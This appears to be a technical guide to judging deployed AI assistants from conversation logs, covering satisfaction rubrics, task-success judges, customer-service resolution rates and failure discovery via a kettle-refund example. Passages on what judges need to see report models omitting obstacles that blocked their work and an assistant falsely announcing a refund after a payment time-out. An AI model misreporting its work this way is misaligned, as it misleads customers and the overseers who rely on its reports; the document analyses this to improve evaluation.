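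3. **Score new conversations.** For each of the 20 items, GPT-4 decides whether it applies to what the user wrote. An item that doesn't apply gets 0, and one that does gets 1 to 10 for its likely effect on the user's overall opinion. The final score is the satisfaction total minus the dissatisfaction total, so it can run from −100 to 100.

With the Copilot rubric, the kettle conversation might get 5 for "Gratitude", 6 for "No Frustration" and 0 for everything else, a total of 11. The method's main attraction is that an operator can see how each item contributed to the total. A weakness is that "No Frustration" applies whenever the user expresses no negative emotion, so a conversation in which the customer quietly gives up still gets points for satisfaction.

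Lin and colleagues tested SPUR on three public collections and 50,000 Copilot conversations, about 400 of which they used for training. They measured accuracy with F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines sensitivity with precision (how often an assigned label is correct). They calculated F1 for each label and averaged the results, weighting each by how common the label was.

| Conversations | SPUR | GPT-4 without a rubric | Best model trained on text embeddings | Reward model |
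|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Copilot | 75.4 | 68.3 | 73.3 | 52.7 |
| MWOZ (bookings) | 59.0 | 53.6 | 52.5 | 40.7 |
| SGD (various services) | 72.6 | 71.9 | 66.3 | 58.6 |
| ReDial (film recommendations) | 66.3 | 57.0 | 58.3 | 48.2 |

Text embeddings are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then use it to train assistants. Lin and colleagues attribute the reward model's poor results to its training on the preferences of people who took no part in the conversation.

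SPUR had the highest F1 on all four collections, but its lead was small on two of them. A score of 75 can also be close to what a program would get without detecting a single unhappy user. If 80% of rated conversations had a thumbs-up, a program that labelled every conversation satisfied would score 71. The Copilot labels come only from users who chose to rate their conversations. SPUR was trained and tested on these users, so its accuracy for the majority who gave no rating is unknown. In the three public collections, the labels came from annotators who read the conversations afterwards.

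The rubrics also transferred poorly. When the researchers replaced the Copilot rubric with one GPT-4 derived from the collection itself, F1 rose by 13% on average. In the rubric for the booking conversations, 14 of the 20 items were new, including one for false confirmations. The kettle shop would therefore need its own rated conversations to get a rubric that covers refunds.

Copilot had already handled more than five billion conversations, so running GPT-4 on all of them was too expensive. Lin and colleagues instead had GPT-4 label a training set for two of the items, "Gratitude" and "Negative Feedback", and trained cheap classifiers to imitate the labels. They ran both classifiers on live conversations for a week and compared the results with users' thumbs ratings. Users gave more of their praise through the button and more of their criticism in words, so counting only thumbs would have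 overestimated satisfaction. This pattern doesn't hold everywhere, since Amazon's users pressed thumbs-down far more than thumbs-up.

Later researchers have used SPUR as a baseline. Wang and colleagues built a version with Qwen3-8B, an open model far smaller than GPT-4, and compared it with four other judges that were given no information about the individual user. Of the five, it was the best at detecting replies that dissatisfied users, with an F1 of 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its scores correlated least with users' ratings, at 0.13. The correlation was low partly because it had only two possible verdicts, while users rated on a five-point scale.

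### ChatGPT's interaction-quality classifier

A judge can look for approval or complaint in the user's next message instead of scoring the conversation against 20 criteria. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) argues that labels from this feedback are less likely to be made up than a model's own opinion of the answer, because they are based on something a person wrote. For example, if a user comes back and says that some tax advice was wrong, the judge doesn't have to know whether it was right. However, this method misses bad advice that the user believes or doesn't comment on.

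OpenAI has applied this approach to about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Chatterji and colleagues picked one message from each conversation. GPT-5 read it with up to ten earlier messages and the next two, looked for satisfaction or dissatisfaction in the user's follow-up, and labelled the exchange good, bad or unknown. Software removed personal details first, and no researcher read the conversations. Good exchanges were about three times as common as bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by July 2025.

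A four-to-one ratio of good to bad exchanges means 80% satisfaction only among the exchanges that received one of those two labels. If 60% of all exchanges are labelled unknown, then 32% are good, 8% are bad, and true satisfaction could be anywhere between 32% and 92%. The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier example, although the missing data here comes from people who typed no reaction rather than people who pressed no button.

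The ratio can also rise when the assistant hasn't improved. Requests for information or advice had a higher ratio than requests to produce something. Over the year to June 2025, the two kinds went from being about equally common to making up 52% and 35% of messages, respectively. That change alone would push the overall ratio up. Other changes had the opposite effect. Messages about images and other media, which had the lowest ratio of any topic, grew from 2% to just over 7% of the total. An analyst would have to compare the ratio within each topic over time to separate better answers from a different mix of requests.

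Comparisons between topics are even harder to interpret. The ratio was above 7 for self-expression, which includes small talk, personal reflection and role play, compared with 2.7 for technical help and 1.7 for images and other media. ChatGPT may have been much better at conversation than at technical help, but users also write differently in the two settings, saying warm things when they chat and pasting in the error when code fails. Someone who asks for a picture will often ask for a change to it, and whether that counts as bad depends on the classifier's instructions. OpenAI published the prompts for its other classifiers but not for this one, so outsiders can't check how it treats such requests or repeat the measurement on other conversations.

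### A test against users' own labels

Saito and colleagues' data allow a stricter test of whether a user's message reveals dissatisfaction, because the users themselves marked the replies that disappointed them. In the English part, a detector had to identify the 147 of 824 user messages that came right after such a reply.

The researchers scored each detector by the area under its precision-recall curve. To picture this, a reviewer would read down a list of messages that the detector has sorted from most to least likely to have followed a disappointing reply. At any point, precision is the share of messages read so far that did follow one, and recall, or sensitivity, is the share of all such messages found so far. The score is the average precision over all levels of recall. Guessing scores 17.8 because about 17.8% of the messages followed a disappointing reply, and that share stays about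 the same however far the reviewer reads down a shuffled list.

| Detector | Assistant's reply only | User's message only | Both | User's previous and current messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, no examples | 20.3 | 25.9 | 19.9 | 23.7 |
| GPT-5.1, two examples | 18.9 | 26.1 | 20.7 | 26.0 |
| BERT-small, trained on the task | 32.0 | 33.1 | 33.0 | 33.2 |
| Local Outlier Factor | 26.2 | 20.0 | 27.5 | 32.8 |

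At a score of 26, roughly three out of four messages that GPT-5.1 flagged would be false alarms. BERT-small, a tiny model by current standards, did better after training on a few hundred labelled messages. It also scored 32.0 without seeing the user's reaction. It may have learned which kinds of reply tend to disappoint people, in which case we can learn little from its success about how people express disappointment.

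Local Outlier Factor, a standard method for finding unusual items in data, improved most when it could compare a message with the same user's previous one. The comparison helped with curt messages, averaging 10 words, whose style differed from that of the previous message. It didn't help with a user who was dissatisfied throughout but never changed style, asking for "10 more" ideas and then "5 more". The comparison brought little or no benefit in Polish, Spanish and Japanese, but those samples had only 20, 6 and 26 conversations.

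These differences are uncertain even in English. Each test used about 250 messages, including about 44 genuine cases, and BERT-small's score when given only the reply typically varied by seven points between random splits of the data. Messages from the same conversation could also appear in both the training and test sets, which may have inflated the trained models' scores.

SPUR's far better results can't be compared directly with these because the two tests measure different things. SPUR labelled whole conversations, which contain many more clues than one message, and a method can score well on weighted F1 largely by recognising the satisfied majority. Its Copilot users had also felt strongly enough to press a feedback button. Saito and colleagues' volunteers marked disappointments that most users would not have reported. Operators need to estimate this kind of mild, unspoken disappointment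 for the people who never rate.

### Combining ratings with predictions

Chen and colleagues trained a predictor on the 1,747 rated OpenHands sessions, used it to estimate ratings for the unrated sessions, and combined those estimates with the users' ratings.

The predictor uses the 15 features above. Language models proposed patterns that distinguished high-rated from low-rated sessions, and experts merged and refined them. Some features describe the user, such as tone and number of messages. Others describe the progress of the work or the assistant's faults, such as ignoring an instruction. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, predicted ratings from these features with a correlation of 0.29. Three general-purpose models from 2025 that read the full record of each session reached between 0.14 and 0.23. They also gave much lower ratings than users did. OpenAI's o3 rarely gave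 five stars, and the three models' ratings were off by 1.7 to 2.1 stars on average, compared with 1.0 for the forest. An operator can correct for low ratings by shifting them up, but that wouldn't raise the correlation.

To compare two versions of the assistant, the researchers took the average human rating of each and adjusted it by the difference between the average predictions for unrated and rated sessions, a technique called prediction-powered inference. This made the confidence intervals around the differences between versions 39.5% narrower on average. For example, when the researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4 using ratings alone, they estimated the newer model's advantage at between −4.0% and 11.8%. Adding predictions narrowed the interval to between 2.0% and 8.1%, which was enough to conclude that users preferred the newer model.

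This gain seems too large given the forest's accuracy. Under the technique's standard formula, a predictor with correlation ρ can at best shrink an interval to √(1 − ρ²) of its former width. With ρ = 0.29, the interval would keep 96% of its width, a gain of 4%. A gain of 40% would require a correlation of about 0.8. One possible explanation is that the forest was trained on some of the same ratings it later helped to adjust, which would make it look more accurate than it is on new sessions. Until someone repeats the comparison with ratings that weren't used to train the forest, it is safer to expect the smaller gain.

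Narrowing the intervals also doesn't correct for non-response. The technique assumes that rated and unrated sessions come from the same population, but OpenHands users who rated had sent more messages than those who didn't. The interval therefore covers only random error in estimating the opinions of people who resemble the raters.

The ratings were still worth collecting because they contradicted the benchmark results that people usually use to choose a model. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven coding benchmarks, but OpenHands users rated it 7.8% lower.

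### Allowing for personal standards

All the methods so far apply one standard to every user. Wang and colleagues' judge did better when given a user's history. To prepare that history, a language model identified from the user's earlier ratings what separated the replies they had given a 3 from those they had given a 4, and the 4s from the 5s. The judge then checked each new reply against these two thresholds. A last step ranked the judge's scores and matched them to the user's usual spread of ratings, so that a strict rater's predicted scores were also low.

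In a test with 20 of the users, the judge detected almost no dissatisfying replies without the history (F1 of 0.05). Adding the history raised F1 to 0.35, and matching the spread of ratings raised it to 0.41. GPT-5.4 mini, a newer and stronger model, reached 0.42 with the same inputs, so information about the user mattered much more than the choice of judge.

Much of the benefit may come from knowing how generously a person rates. One comparison method used no rubrics and simply reused the ratings that the same user had given to similar replies. Its correlation with the true ratings was 0.33, close to the full judge's 0.36. But it was much worse at finding the replies that had dissatisfied people (an F1 of 0.24 against 0.37), which are the ones an operator most wants to find.

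Users' rating histories are hard to get in practice. Wang and colleagues paid people, many of them students, to hold planning conversations in Chinese and rate the replies. Real users rarely give that many ratings. In the OpenHands study, only 13% contributed ratings in more than one session, and most of those did so in just two. An operator could recruit a panel of regular users to rate everything for a month, but the resulting estimates may not hold for the kinds of users who wouldn't join a panel.

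## Judging whether the assistant completed the task

An operator that reports a success rate may have counted transcripts that look finished, users who stopped asking for help, or requests that the assistant actually carried out. Only the last is task success. The first two can be counted from the log alone, which makes them much easier to measure, and operators often use them as substitutes. Small changes to the kettle refund example are enough to make the three counts differ.

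| What happened | Transcript looks finished | Customer stopped asking | Customer has the $40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refund arrives on time | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The card has expired and the bank returns the money | Yes | Yes, for nine days | No |
| The payment system rejects the request, but the assistant says the refund is on its way | Yes, unless the judge reads the tool results | Yes, at first | No |
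| The refund goes through, but the chat crashes before the assistant confirms it | No | No, the customer writes again | Yes |
| The refund arrives late, after the customer has asked about it three times | Yes | No | Yes |

Both substitutes record a failure when the chat crashes, even though the customer gets the money, so an operator can't assume that a success rate based on the log is always too high.

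Many requests involve nothing like a payment record. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that about a third of conversations in Claude's chat service and in Cowork, a product for longer tasks, produced an explanation, advice or some other conversational answer. Another third produced a written document. In these cases the judge can read the finished product, and can compare a translation with the original or a summary with the full report. Code made up about a sixth, and reading code isn't enough to confirm that it runs.

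### Anthropic's task-success measure

Anthropic measures success by having Claude read the transcript and judge the outcome. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a million conversations from Claude.ai, the company's chat service, and a million records from its API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. All came from one week in November 2025. Claude judged 67% of the Claude.ai conversations successful, compared with 49% of the API records. Within Claude.ai, the rate was 61% for developing and debugging software and 78% for help with everyday personal life.

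The 67% success rate for Claude.ai and the 49% rate for the API measure different things, so they don't show that Claude serves individuals better than businesses. A Claude.ai record is a whole conversation, in which the user can correct a misunderstanding and try again. An API record is one prompt and one response, sometimes from the middle of a longer session, because the requests reach Anthropic with nothing to link them to earlier exchanges. If the kettle shop's assistant ran on the API, one record might contain only the order lookup, and a judge deciding whether the customer got a refund would have to mark the task as failed or guess. Computing tasks also make up a larger share of the API records (52%) than of the Claude.ai conversations (36%). Task length doesn't explain the API's lower rate, since Claude estimated that a person would need 1.7 hours for the average API task and 3.1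 hours for the average Claude.ai task.

Software and personal requests are easier to compare, because both rates come from whole conversations. Appel and colleagues link the difference to difficulty, as software requests need more specialised knowledge. The difference may also come partly from what users reveal. A programmer who runs the code and sees an error pastes it into the chat, where the judge can read it, while someone who uses a poor packing list finds out on holiday and may never mention it to Claude.

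Before relying on the measure, the team compared it with human ratings. For Claude.ai, a researcher read a small set of transcripts that users had sent feedback on, because Anthropic has permission to look at those conversations. For the API, the team used internal and synthetic records. Claude's ratings of success matched the human ratings better with a simple prompt than with a detailed one. Having Claude reason before it answered substantially improved three other measures, but the team didn't keep that step for measuring success.

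Appel and colleagues don't explain why the simple prompt did better. Detailed criteria may help a judge with a narrow task, such as applying the kettle shop's refund rubric, but hinder it when one prompt has to cover requests as different as debugging code and planning dinner.

The test was probably easier than the real job, because conversations that prompt feedback are likely to contain clearer signs of success or failure than those that don't. The report calls its measures "directionally accurate" and warns against treating any of them as exact. That is good enough to support the finding that software requests fail more often than personal ones. But Anthropic also uses the success rates to adjust a forecast of how much AI will add to annual growth in US labour productivity. According to Anthropic's summary, the forecast falls from 1.8 percentage points to 1.2 with the Claude.ai rates and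 to 1.0 with the API rates. This adjustment requires the rates themselves to be accurate, not just the direction of the differences between them, and it depends on verdicts about single exchanges.

Most of the conversations came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also did the grading. Apart from any self-preference, a model that grades its own work has the same gaps in its knowledge as when it did the work. If it wrongly treats a herbal remedy as a cure for migraine, it will give that answer and then mark it correct.

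Success rates from logs also depend on which tasks users bring. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses a fixed collection of software tasks, and Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time on those that take a person about two hours. In the API records, the success rate fell to 50% at tasks of 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, it would reach 50% at about 19 hours if the trend continued. Claude estimated the task durations in both sets of logs and also judged success. Appel and colleagues point out that users may avoid tasks they expect to fail, and that in a chat they can break a long task into steps. They add that a better model might not raise the success rate, because users may bring it harder work. An operator whose success rate stays flat after an upgrade therefore can't conclude that the upgrade failed. It would have to test both versions on the same requests.

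In March, Anthropic (2026) applied the same measure to conversations from February. People who had signed up at least six months earlier succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The difference was about 3 points when the researchers compared people doing the same kind of task, and about 4 when they also allowed for the model, the purpose and the country. People may get better at using Claude with practice, but those who got poor results are also more likely to have left within six months. Another possible explanation is that experienced users state their requests more clearly, which makes it easier for Claude, as the judge, to recognise a finished task.

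The March report also describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, splits a coding job into smaller API calls, which the analysis labels as separate tasks. Claude Code had grown to make up a large share of the API sample. The API success rate could therefore change because of how software divides up the work, even if Claude completes just as many jobs.

By June, Anthropic had decided that chat transcripts no longer fully captured how people used Claude. It began to sample conversations continuously, labeled what each one produced, and linked survey responses from about 9,700 users to their usage. Claude found some kind of product in 93% of chat and Cowork conversations, but this is weak evidence of success, because an assistant can produce a complete report that is wrong. The survey can cover what happened after a conversation ended, but it records users' opinions and leaves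 out infrequent users.

The June data also show that judges can't always rely on users' reactions. When people write a blog post or article in chat or Cowork, the median conversation has 13 exchanges. In Claude Code, the median session that produces a blog post has only one human prompt, so the log contains no later message in which the user might approve or complain.

### Resolution rates in customer service

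Some companies that sell support assistants charge for each resolved conversation, so they have to define success precisely. Fin, an assistant from the software company Intercom, costs $0.99 per resolution. Fin's documentation defines a resolution by what the customer does after the assistant's last answer. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* adds the case of a customer who asks for a person and then stops replying.

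| What the customer does | Does it count as resolved? |
|---|---|
| Writes "Ok thanks" | Yes, "confirmed" |
| Writes nothing for 24 hours after an answer | Yes, "assumed" |
| Leaves in frustration without asking for more help | Yes, "assumed" |
| Asks for a person, then doesn't supply the details that Fin is set to collect first | Yes |
| Asks a follow-up question or asks for a person | No |
| Doesn't reply when Fin asks a clarifying question | No |
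| Comes back to the same conversation for more help | The company cancels the charge |

The kettle customer also typed "ok thanks", so the conversation with the expired card would count as a confirmed resolution.

There is a reasonable case for counting silence as success, because many people who get a good answer close the window without saying so, and a rule that required confirmation would miss them. The rule that counts silence also excludes customers who never got an answer. The company cancels the charge if the customer returns, even in a later billing period, but only when they return to the same conversation. *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), a post on Intercom's forum, gives an example this would miss, in which a customer finds the answer useless and emails the support address three days later.

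An operator can match accounts across chat, email and telephone to look for customers who stopped replying but still needed help. Suppose 1,000 customers went silent after an answer, and 120 of them contacted the shop about the same order within two weeks. Someone would have to read those 120 cases to exclude the few that are new questions. The rest are failures that the resolution rate counted as successes. The true number of failures is higher, since some customers give up without contacting anyone.

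Zendesk, another seller of support software, adds a check by a language model. Under the rules in Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, which predate changes in May 2026, a model reads the conversation after a set period and judges whether the assistant satisfied the customer's request. If it didn't, the conversation doesn't count as a resolution. This can exclude conversations in which the customer left without replying to an irrelevant answer, which Fin's definition would count. The model can't detect the expired card, because it evaluates only the text of the conversation. The same rules also counted some automatic replies to support tickets as resolutions if nobody wrote back within 72 hours. Zendesk stopped charging for those in May.

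Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) also introduced two grades of success. In a "contained" resolution, the assistant handled a meaningful request without human involvement or follow-up. A "verified" resolution also requires signals that the outcome was complete and satisfactory. Zendesk charges only for verified resolutions. Its reported success rate used to count only those, but now counts both grades. If 450 of a shop's 1,000 conversations are verified resolutions and another 150 are contained, its rate rises from 45% to 60% although the assistant has done nothing differently. Zendesk warned customers to expect an increase and recalculated up to two years of past figures, so the trend on a shop's dashboard remains consistent. However, figures the shop recorded before the change are no longer comparable with those on the dashboard.

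A shop also can't choose between Fin and Zendesk by comparing their resolution rates, because the two companies define a resolution differently. Each company decides which conversations meet its definition and bills for them. The shop can check the bills by drawing a random sample of billed conversations each month and looking up whether those customers got what they asked for.

### What a judge needs to see

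A judge can't detect that a reply contradicts the retrieved passages if it sees only the reply. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain the answer. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs, presumably because it was fluent and suitably cautious. When the same judge also saw the passages, it flagged the reply, because one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

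Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho made this kind of comparison on seven public benchmarks with three judges, the most expensive of which cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. They kept the judge and prompt the same and changed only the evidence. On one benchmark, they scored each judge by averaging its sensitivity and specificity, so guessing would score 0.5. The three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source material and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The worst judge with the source was therefore far better than the best without it, so an operator should get the right records to a cheap judge before paying for an expensive one. Even with the source, the judges were wrong about a fifth of the time.

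Giving the judge the source helped it detect real errors, and stating the requirements did the most to reduce false complaints. The kettle shop's judge therefore needs both the shop's records and its rules.

However, the judge doesn't need every document the shop has. In the experiments, a judge given only the most relevant 11% of a source kept 98% of the sensitivity it had with the full text, and mixing the source with ten irrelevant documents reduced sensitivity by 2 to 5 percentage points. A plausible but wrong document was more harmful, raising the number of false complaints per error-free answer from 12.4 to 20.9. Giving the judge last year's returns policy could similarly lead to more false complaints.

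Showing the judge an example of a correct answer helped on questions with a single right answer, much as a worked solution helped GPT-4 grade mathematics. It reduced precision on summaries of news articles, where many different answers can be good. Giving the judge the article had increased its precision, but adding a correct example summary removed 82% of that gain. The judge may have treated differences from the example as errors. A shop that shows its judge one ideal refund conversation risks the same result when the assistant solves the problem in another way.

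Mistaken verdicts do more damage when a system acts on them. In one experiment, a model revised its answers after comments from a judge that hadn't seen the instructions those answers had to follow. The share of requirements that the answers met fell from 84% to 70%. When the researchers told the model to revise without giving it any comments, the share rose to 87%. The damage was nearly as great when the judge saw the user's request, as it does in most deployments, and lacked only the constraints. The kettle shop would create this situation if it showed the judge the customer's messages but not the shop's system instructions.

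These experiments compare texts with other texts, and most of the numerical predictions from the researchers' theory failed, so the effects may differ in size in support logs. The effects are in the same direction as those Mohammadi found at the simulated refund desk, which is closer to an operator's situation.

A judge that reads only the final message also depends on the assistant to admit what went wrong. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), the company's newest models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

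Suppose the payment system times out during the kettle refund. One version of the assistant writes that it couldn't confirm the refund, and another writes that the refund is on its way. A judge that reads only the final message will fail the honest version and pass the other, so the shop's measured success rate would rise if it switched to the version that conceals problems. A judge that also reads the tool results can see the time-out and mark the false assurance as a failure. OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding assistant. The kettle shop could also instruct its assistant to report anything that blocks a refund, but it would still need the tool results to check whether the assistant complies.

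### Judges that use tools

Tool results in the log stop when the conversation ends. To discover that the bank returned the $40, somebody or something has to look at the payment records later. You and colleagues describe judges that do this as working in a loop. The judge keeps a state, which contains the conversation and everything it has found so far. It takes an action, such as a database query, gets a result and updates the state. When it has finished checking, it derives the verdict ŷ from the final state:

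new state = u(old state, action, result)

ŷ = g(final state)

Here u is the rule for adding a finding and g is the rule for reaching a verdict. For the kettle conversation, the loop might run as follows:

1. The judge reads the transcript and notes what it has to check, a refund of $40 on this order.
2. It searches the payment records for the order and finds a refund that the system accepted on the day of the conversation.
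3. Because acceptance doesn't prove that the money arrived, it searches for later entries and finds that the bank returned the $40 two days afterwards.
4. It marks the task as failed and cites the bank's entry.

The operator can fix the sequence of checks in advance or let the judge choose each check based on the result of the last. A fixed sequence suits refunds. Once a language model has identified what the customer asked for, an ordinary program can do the rest. Requests that vary more need a judge that can choose its own checks. To assess a software repair, for example, the judge may have to open several files and run the tests, then look up how an unfamiliar library behaves. You et al. argue that without such checks, a judge may penalise a valid solution because it uses a method the judge doesn't know.

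It isn't yet clear how much more accurate these judges are. You et al. compared five of them on three benchmarks and found uneven gains. The benchmarks mainly tested whether judges shared people's preferences between answers, so a judge had little to gain from looking up a payment. The survey calls for tests of how reliably judges find the evidence they need.

A judge with access to live systems can also do damage if it verifies a step by running it again. Rerunning a calculation is safe, but repeating the kettle refund would pay the customer twice, so the judge should have read-only access to the payment records or work on a copy. The shop also can't give a final verdict until its ten working days have passed, because on the day of the conversation the records show an accepted refund whether or not the card has expired.

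An accurate record may not show who completed the task. If the assistant's $40 refund bounces, the customer phones, and a staff member sends the money to a new card, the payment records will still show that the customer got the money. The judge has to check that the payment came from the assistant's request before crediting the assistant with a success.

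## Finding failures that recur across many conversations

If the kettle shop measures a success rate of 90%, its engineers know that one conversation in ten went wrong, but not what to fix. They need to find out whether those conversations failed in a hundred unrelated ways or mostly in three. A failure pattern is a kind of fault that recurs across conversations, and people easily confuse it with three other things.

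| | Example at the kettle shop |
|---|---|
| Single error | One reply gives the wrong delivery date, and nobody finds another like it |
| Complaint | A customer writes, "Where is my money?" |
| Failure pattern | In 37 conversations this month, the assistant announced a refund after the payment system had timed out |
| Root cause | The payment software returns the same message for a time-out as for an accepted refund |

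A customer may complain because they dislike the 30-day rule, even though the assistant did nothing wrong, and many faults draw no complaint. The log often doesn't show the root cause, and one cause can produce several patterns. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for probing models with test questions, adds that a pattern should capture how the model fails rather than the topic of the question, so "refunds" would not qualify.

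### Counting known failures and discovering new ones

Once someone has named a pattern, a judge can check every conversation for it with a yes/no question, and the operator can count the answers. This works even for very rare events. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found requests that broke the company's election rules in about 0.002% of them, and requests for advice on whom or what to vote for in about 0.01%.

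In a sample of 250,000 conversations, 0.002% is five conversations. If the sample was a simple random one, chance alone could have produced anything from two to about twelve. A judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 sound conversations would add 25 false cases to those five. At such low rates, somebody has to read the flagged conversations before anyone relies on the count.

Counting can't reveal a failure that nobody has thought to ask about. If the shop's assistant has started telling customers to post broken kettles to a warehouse that closed in March, the existing questions won't detect it. A person or a model has to read conversations without a fixed list of faults to find it.

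### Reading a sample by hand

*AI Evals*, a guide that grew out of a course for more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, describes a manual method adapted from qualitative social research. The numbers it gives are rules of thumb from practice.

A person who knows the product and its users starts by reading at least 30 conversations and writing a free-form note on whatever looks wrong. If a conversation has several errors, the reader can record only the first, since early errors often cause later ones. The reader also notes faults unrelated to the model, such as a missing tracking link, but waits until later to look for causes. Next, the reader sorts the notes into named groups and counts the notes in each. The reader then continues through at least 100 conversations in total, until new ones stop adding or changing groups.

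For the kettle shop, the result might look like this:

| A typical note | Group | Count in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| "Wants order number, but it's in the first message" | Asks for information it already has | 9 |
| "Customer had to ask where the parcel was" | No tracking link | 6 |
| "Says refund issued, tool result shows time-out" | Announces a refund that didn't happen | 4 |
| "Told her 14 days, policy is 30" | Misstates the returns policy | 3 |

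The counts are rough. If the 100 conversations are a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 10% for a group with four cases, and from 4% to 16% for one with nine, so the shop can't be sure that the first group is more common than the third. It may want to fix the false refunds first anyway, because they cost customers money.

*AI Evals* recommends reading the first 30 conversations without a language model, because a model's guesses can bias the reader's judgement. After that, a model can search the remaining conversations for similar cases and help group the notes, while the reader accepts or rejects each suggestion. The guide also favours giving a single expert the final say. This avoids long arguments over definitions, but the categories may miss problems the expert has never experienced, such as replies that leave customers waiting for a refund.

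### Criteria that change during grading

It can be difficult to define a failure before reading any conversations. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) studied people using EvalGen, a tool that helps users write automatic checks and compare them with their own grades. It found that people need criteria to grade outputs but also work out their criteria by grading, which the paper calls "criteria drift". Some criteria depended on the particular outputs people had seen, so nobody could have written them down in advance.

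A reviewer at the kettle shop might at first pass every reply that promises a refund within five working days. At the 60th conversation, after seeing three customers whose cards had expired, the reviewer decides that a good reply should ask whether the card is still valid. If the reviewer failed 4 of the first 50 conversations and 11 of the next 50, the stricter standard may explain the increase, and the assistant may have been equally good throughout.

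The new criterion is an improvement, since the reviewer has learned something about what customers need, but the early grades can't be compared with the late ones. The shop can solve this by letting the criteria change during a first reading, then writing them down and regrading the whole sample in random order. The problem returns whenever the assistant changes, because a new version may fail in ways the written criteria don't cover. *AI Evals* therefore advises repeating the open-ended reading periodically.

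### How many conversations to read

A failure that occurs in a share p of conversations has the following probability of appearing at least once in a random sample of n:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a failure occurs in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, a reviewer who reads a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of never seeing it. A reviewer who sees it only once still can't tell that it recurs.

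| Random sample | Chance of at least one case | Chance of at least three cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.02% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 8% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 58% |
| 6,300 | 99.8% | 95% |

When someone reads conversations and groups the failures by hand, they have probably found the common failures once new conversations stop revealing new groups. A failure that occurs in 5% of conversations has a 99% chance of appearing in a sample of 100. A failure that occurs in 0.1% of conversations would affect 50 customers a day if the assistant had 50,000 daily conversations, but a team that read only 100 conversations would almost certainly miss the pattern.

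If the reviewer finds no case of a failure in n random conversations, the failure rate is probably below 3/n, with 95% confidence. For example, after 1,000 conversations with no cases, the failure could still occur in 1 in 500.

The operator's sampling method also affects what it will find. For some analyses with Clio, its log-analysis system described below, Anthropic sampled the assistant's outputs and then kept one per conversation, which made long conversations more likely to enter the sample. For others, it sampled conversations directly. A fault that makes conversations longer will look more common with the first method.

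### What bad ratings and judge flags hide

Reading only conversations with a thumbs-down finds some failures much faster. Suppose a failure affects 50 of 50,000 conversations, and 10% of customers who encounter it press thumbs-down, compared with 1% of everyone else. About 505 conversations then get a thumbs-down, and about 5 of those, or 1%, contain the failure. That is ten times the rate across all conversations, so reading 100 thumbs-down conversations gives a 63% chance of seeing the failure, compared with 10% for 100 random ones.

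This advantage disappears when customers don't notice the fault. A customer who believes a false refund announcement has no more reason than anyone else to press thumbs-down, and may be less likely to.

Judges can flag failures that customers don't notice, but their flags lead reviewers towards faults that the rubric already describes. In Mohammadi's simulated refund desk, the judge that checked every step missed most of the invented promises in replies. A sample of only flagged conversations will leave out any failures that judges miss. The next section discusses how many real failures they miss.

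The unflagged conversations can contain more failures than the flagged ones. Suppose a judge flags 1,000 of the shop's 50,000 conversations, and reviewers confirm 300 failures among them. The reviewers also read 98 of the 49,000 unflagged conversations, one in 500, and find one failure. That suggests about 500 failures among all the unflagged conversations. The estimate is very uncertain, but without those 98 conversations the shop would have no estimate of how many failures its judge misses.

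*AI Evals* suggests starting with a random sample and using existing checks and outlier detection to find more problems. It also recommends having a model pick a varied initial pool, so that the person reading the conversations sees more kinds of failure. But such a pool overrepresents unusual conversations, so it can't be used to calculate failure rates. An operator can use varied or flagged samples to discover recurring failures, then estimate how common they are from a random sample.

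### Clio

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to find patterns in conversations with Claude without having people read them. It works in stages:

1. **Summarise.** Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model, reads each conversation and answers a question about it in at most two sentences, leaving out names and other identifying details. The usual question is what the user's overall request was. Clio calls each such attribute a facet, and ordinary software can compute some of them, such as the number of turns.
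2. **Convert to vectors.** An embedding model turns each summary into 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings lie close together.
3. **Cluster.** An algorithm called k-means starts with k centres, assigns every summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its summaries, and repeats. This reduces the total squared distance between summaries and their centres. For large collections, k can run into the thousands.
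4. **Name.** Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads 50 random summaries from a cluster and the 50 nearest ones outside it, then writes a short name and a two-sentence description that separate the two.
5. **Arrange.** Claude groups the clusters under broader headings, and analysts browse them as a tree or a map. They can colour the map by another facet, such as language.

Processing 100,000 conversations of average length cost about $49 at 2024 prices, of which $45 was for the summaries. The kettle shop could have processed a full day's conversations for about $25.

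Staff checked each stage separately on real conversations. The team also generated artificial conversations on known topics and measured how often Clio placed them under the right topic.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Accurate summaries, 200 real conversations | 96% |
| Accurate cluster names, ordinary conversations | 99% |
| Accurate cluster names, conversations flagged as harmful | 96% |
| Conversations that clearly didn't belong in their cluster | 3% on average |
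| Artificial conversations on 20 ordinary topics, correctly placed | 94% (guessing: 5%) |
| Artificial conversations on 18 harmful topics, correctly placed | 84% |

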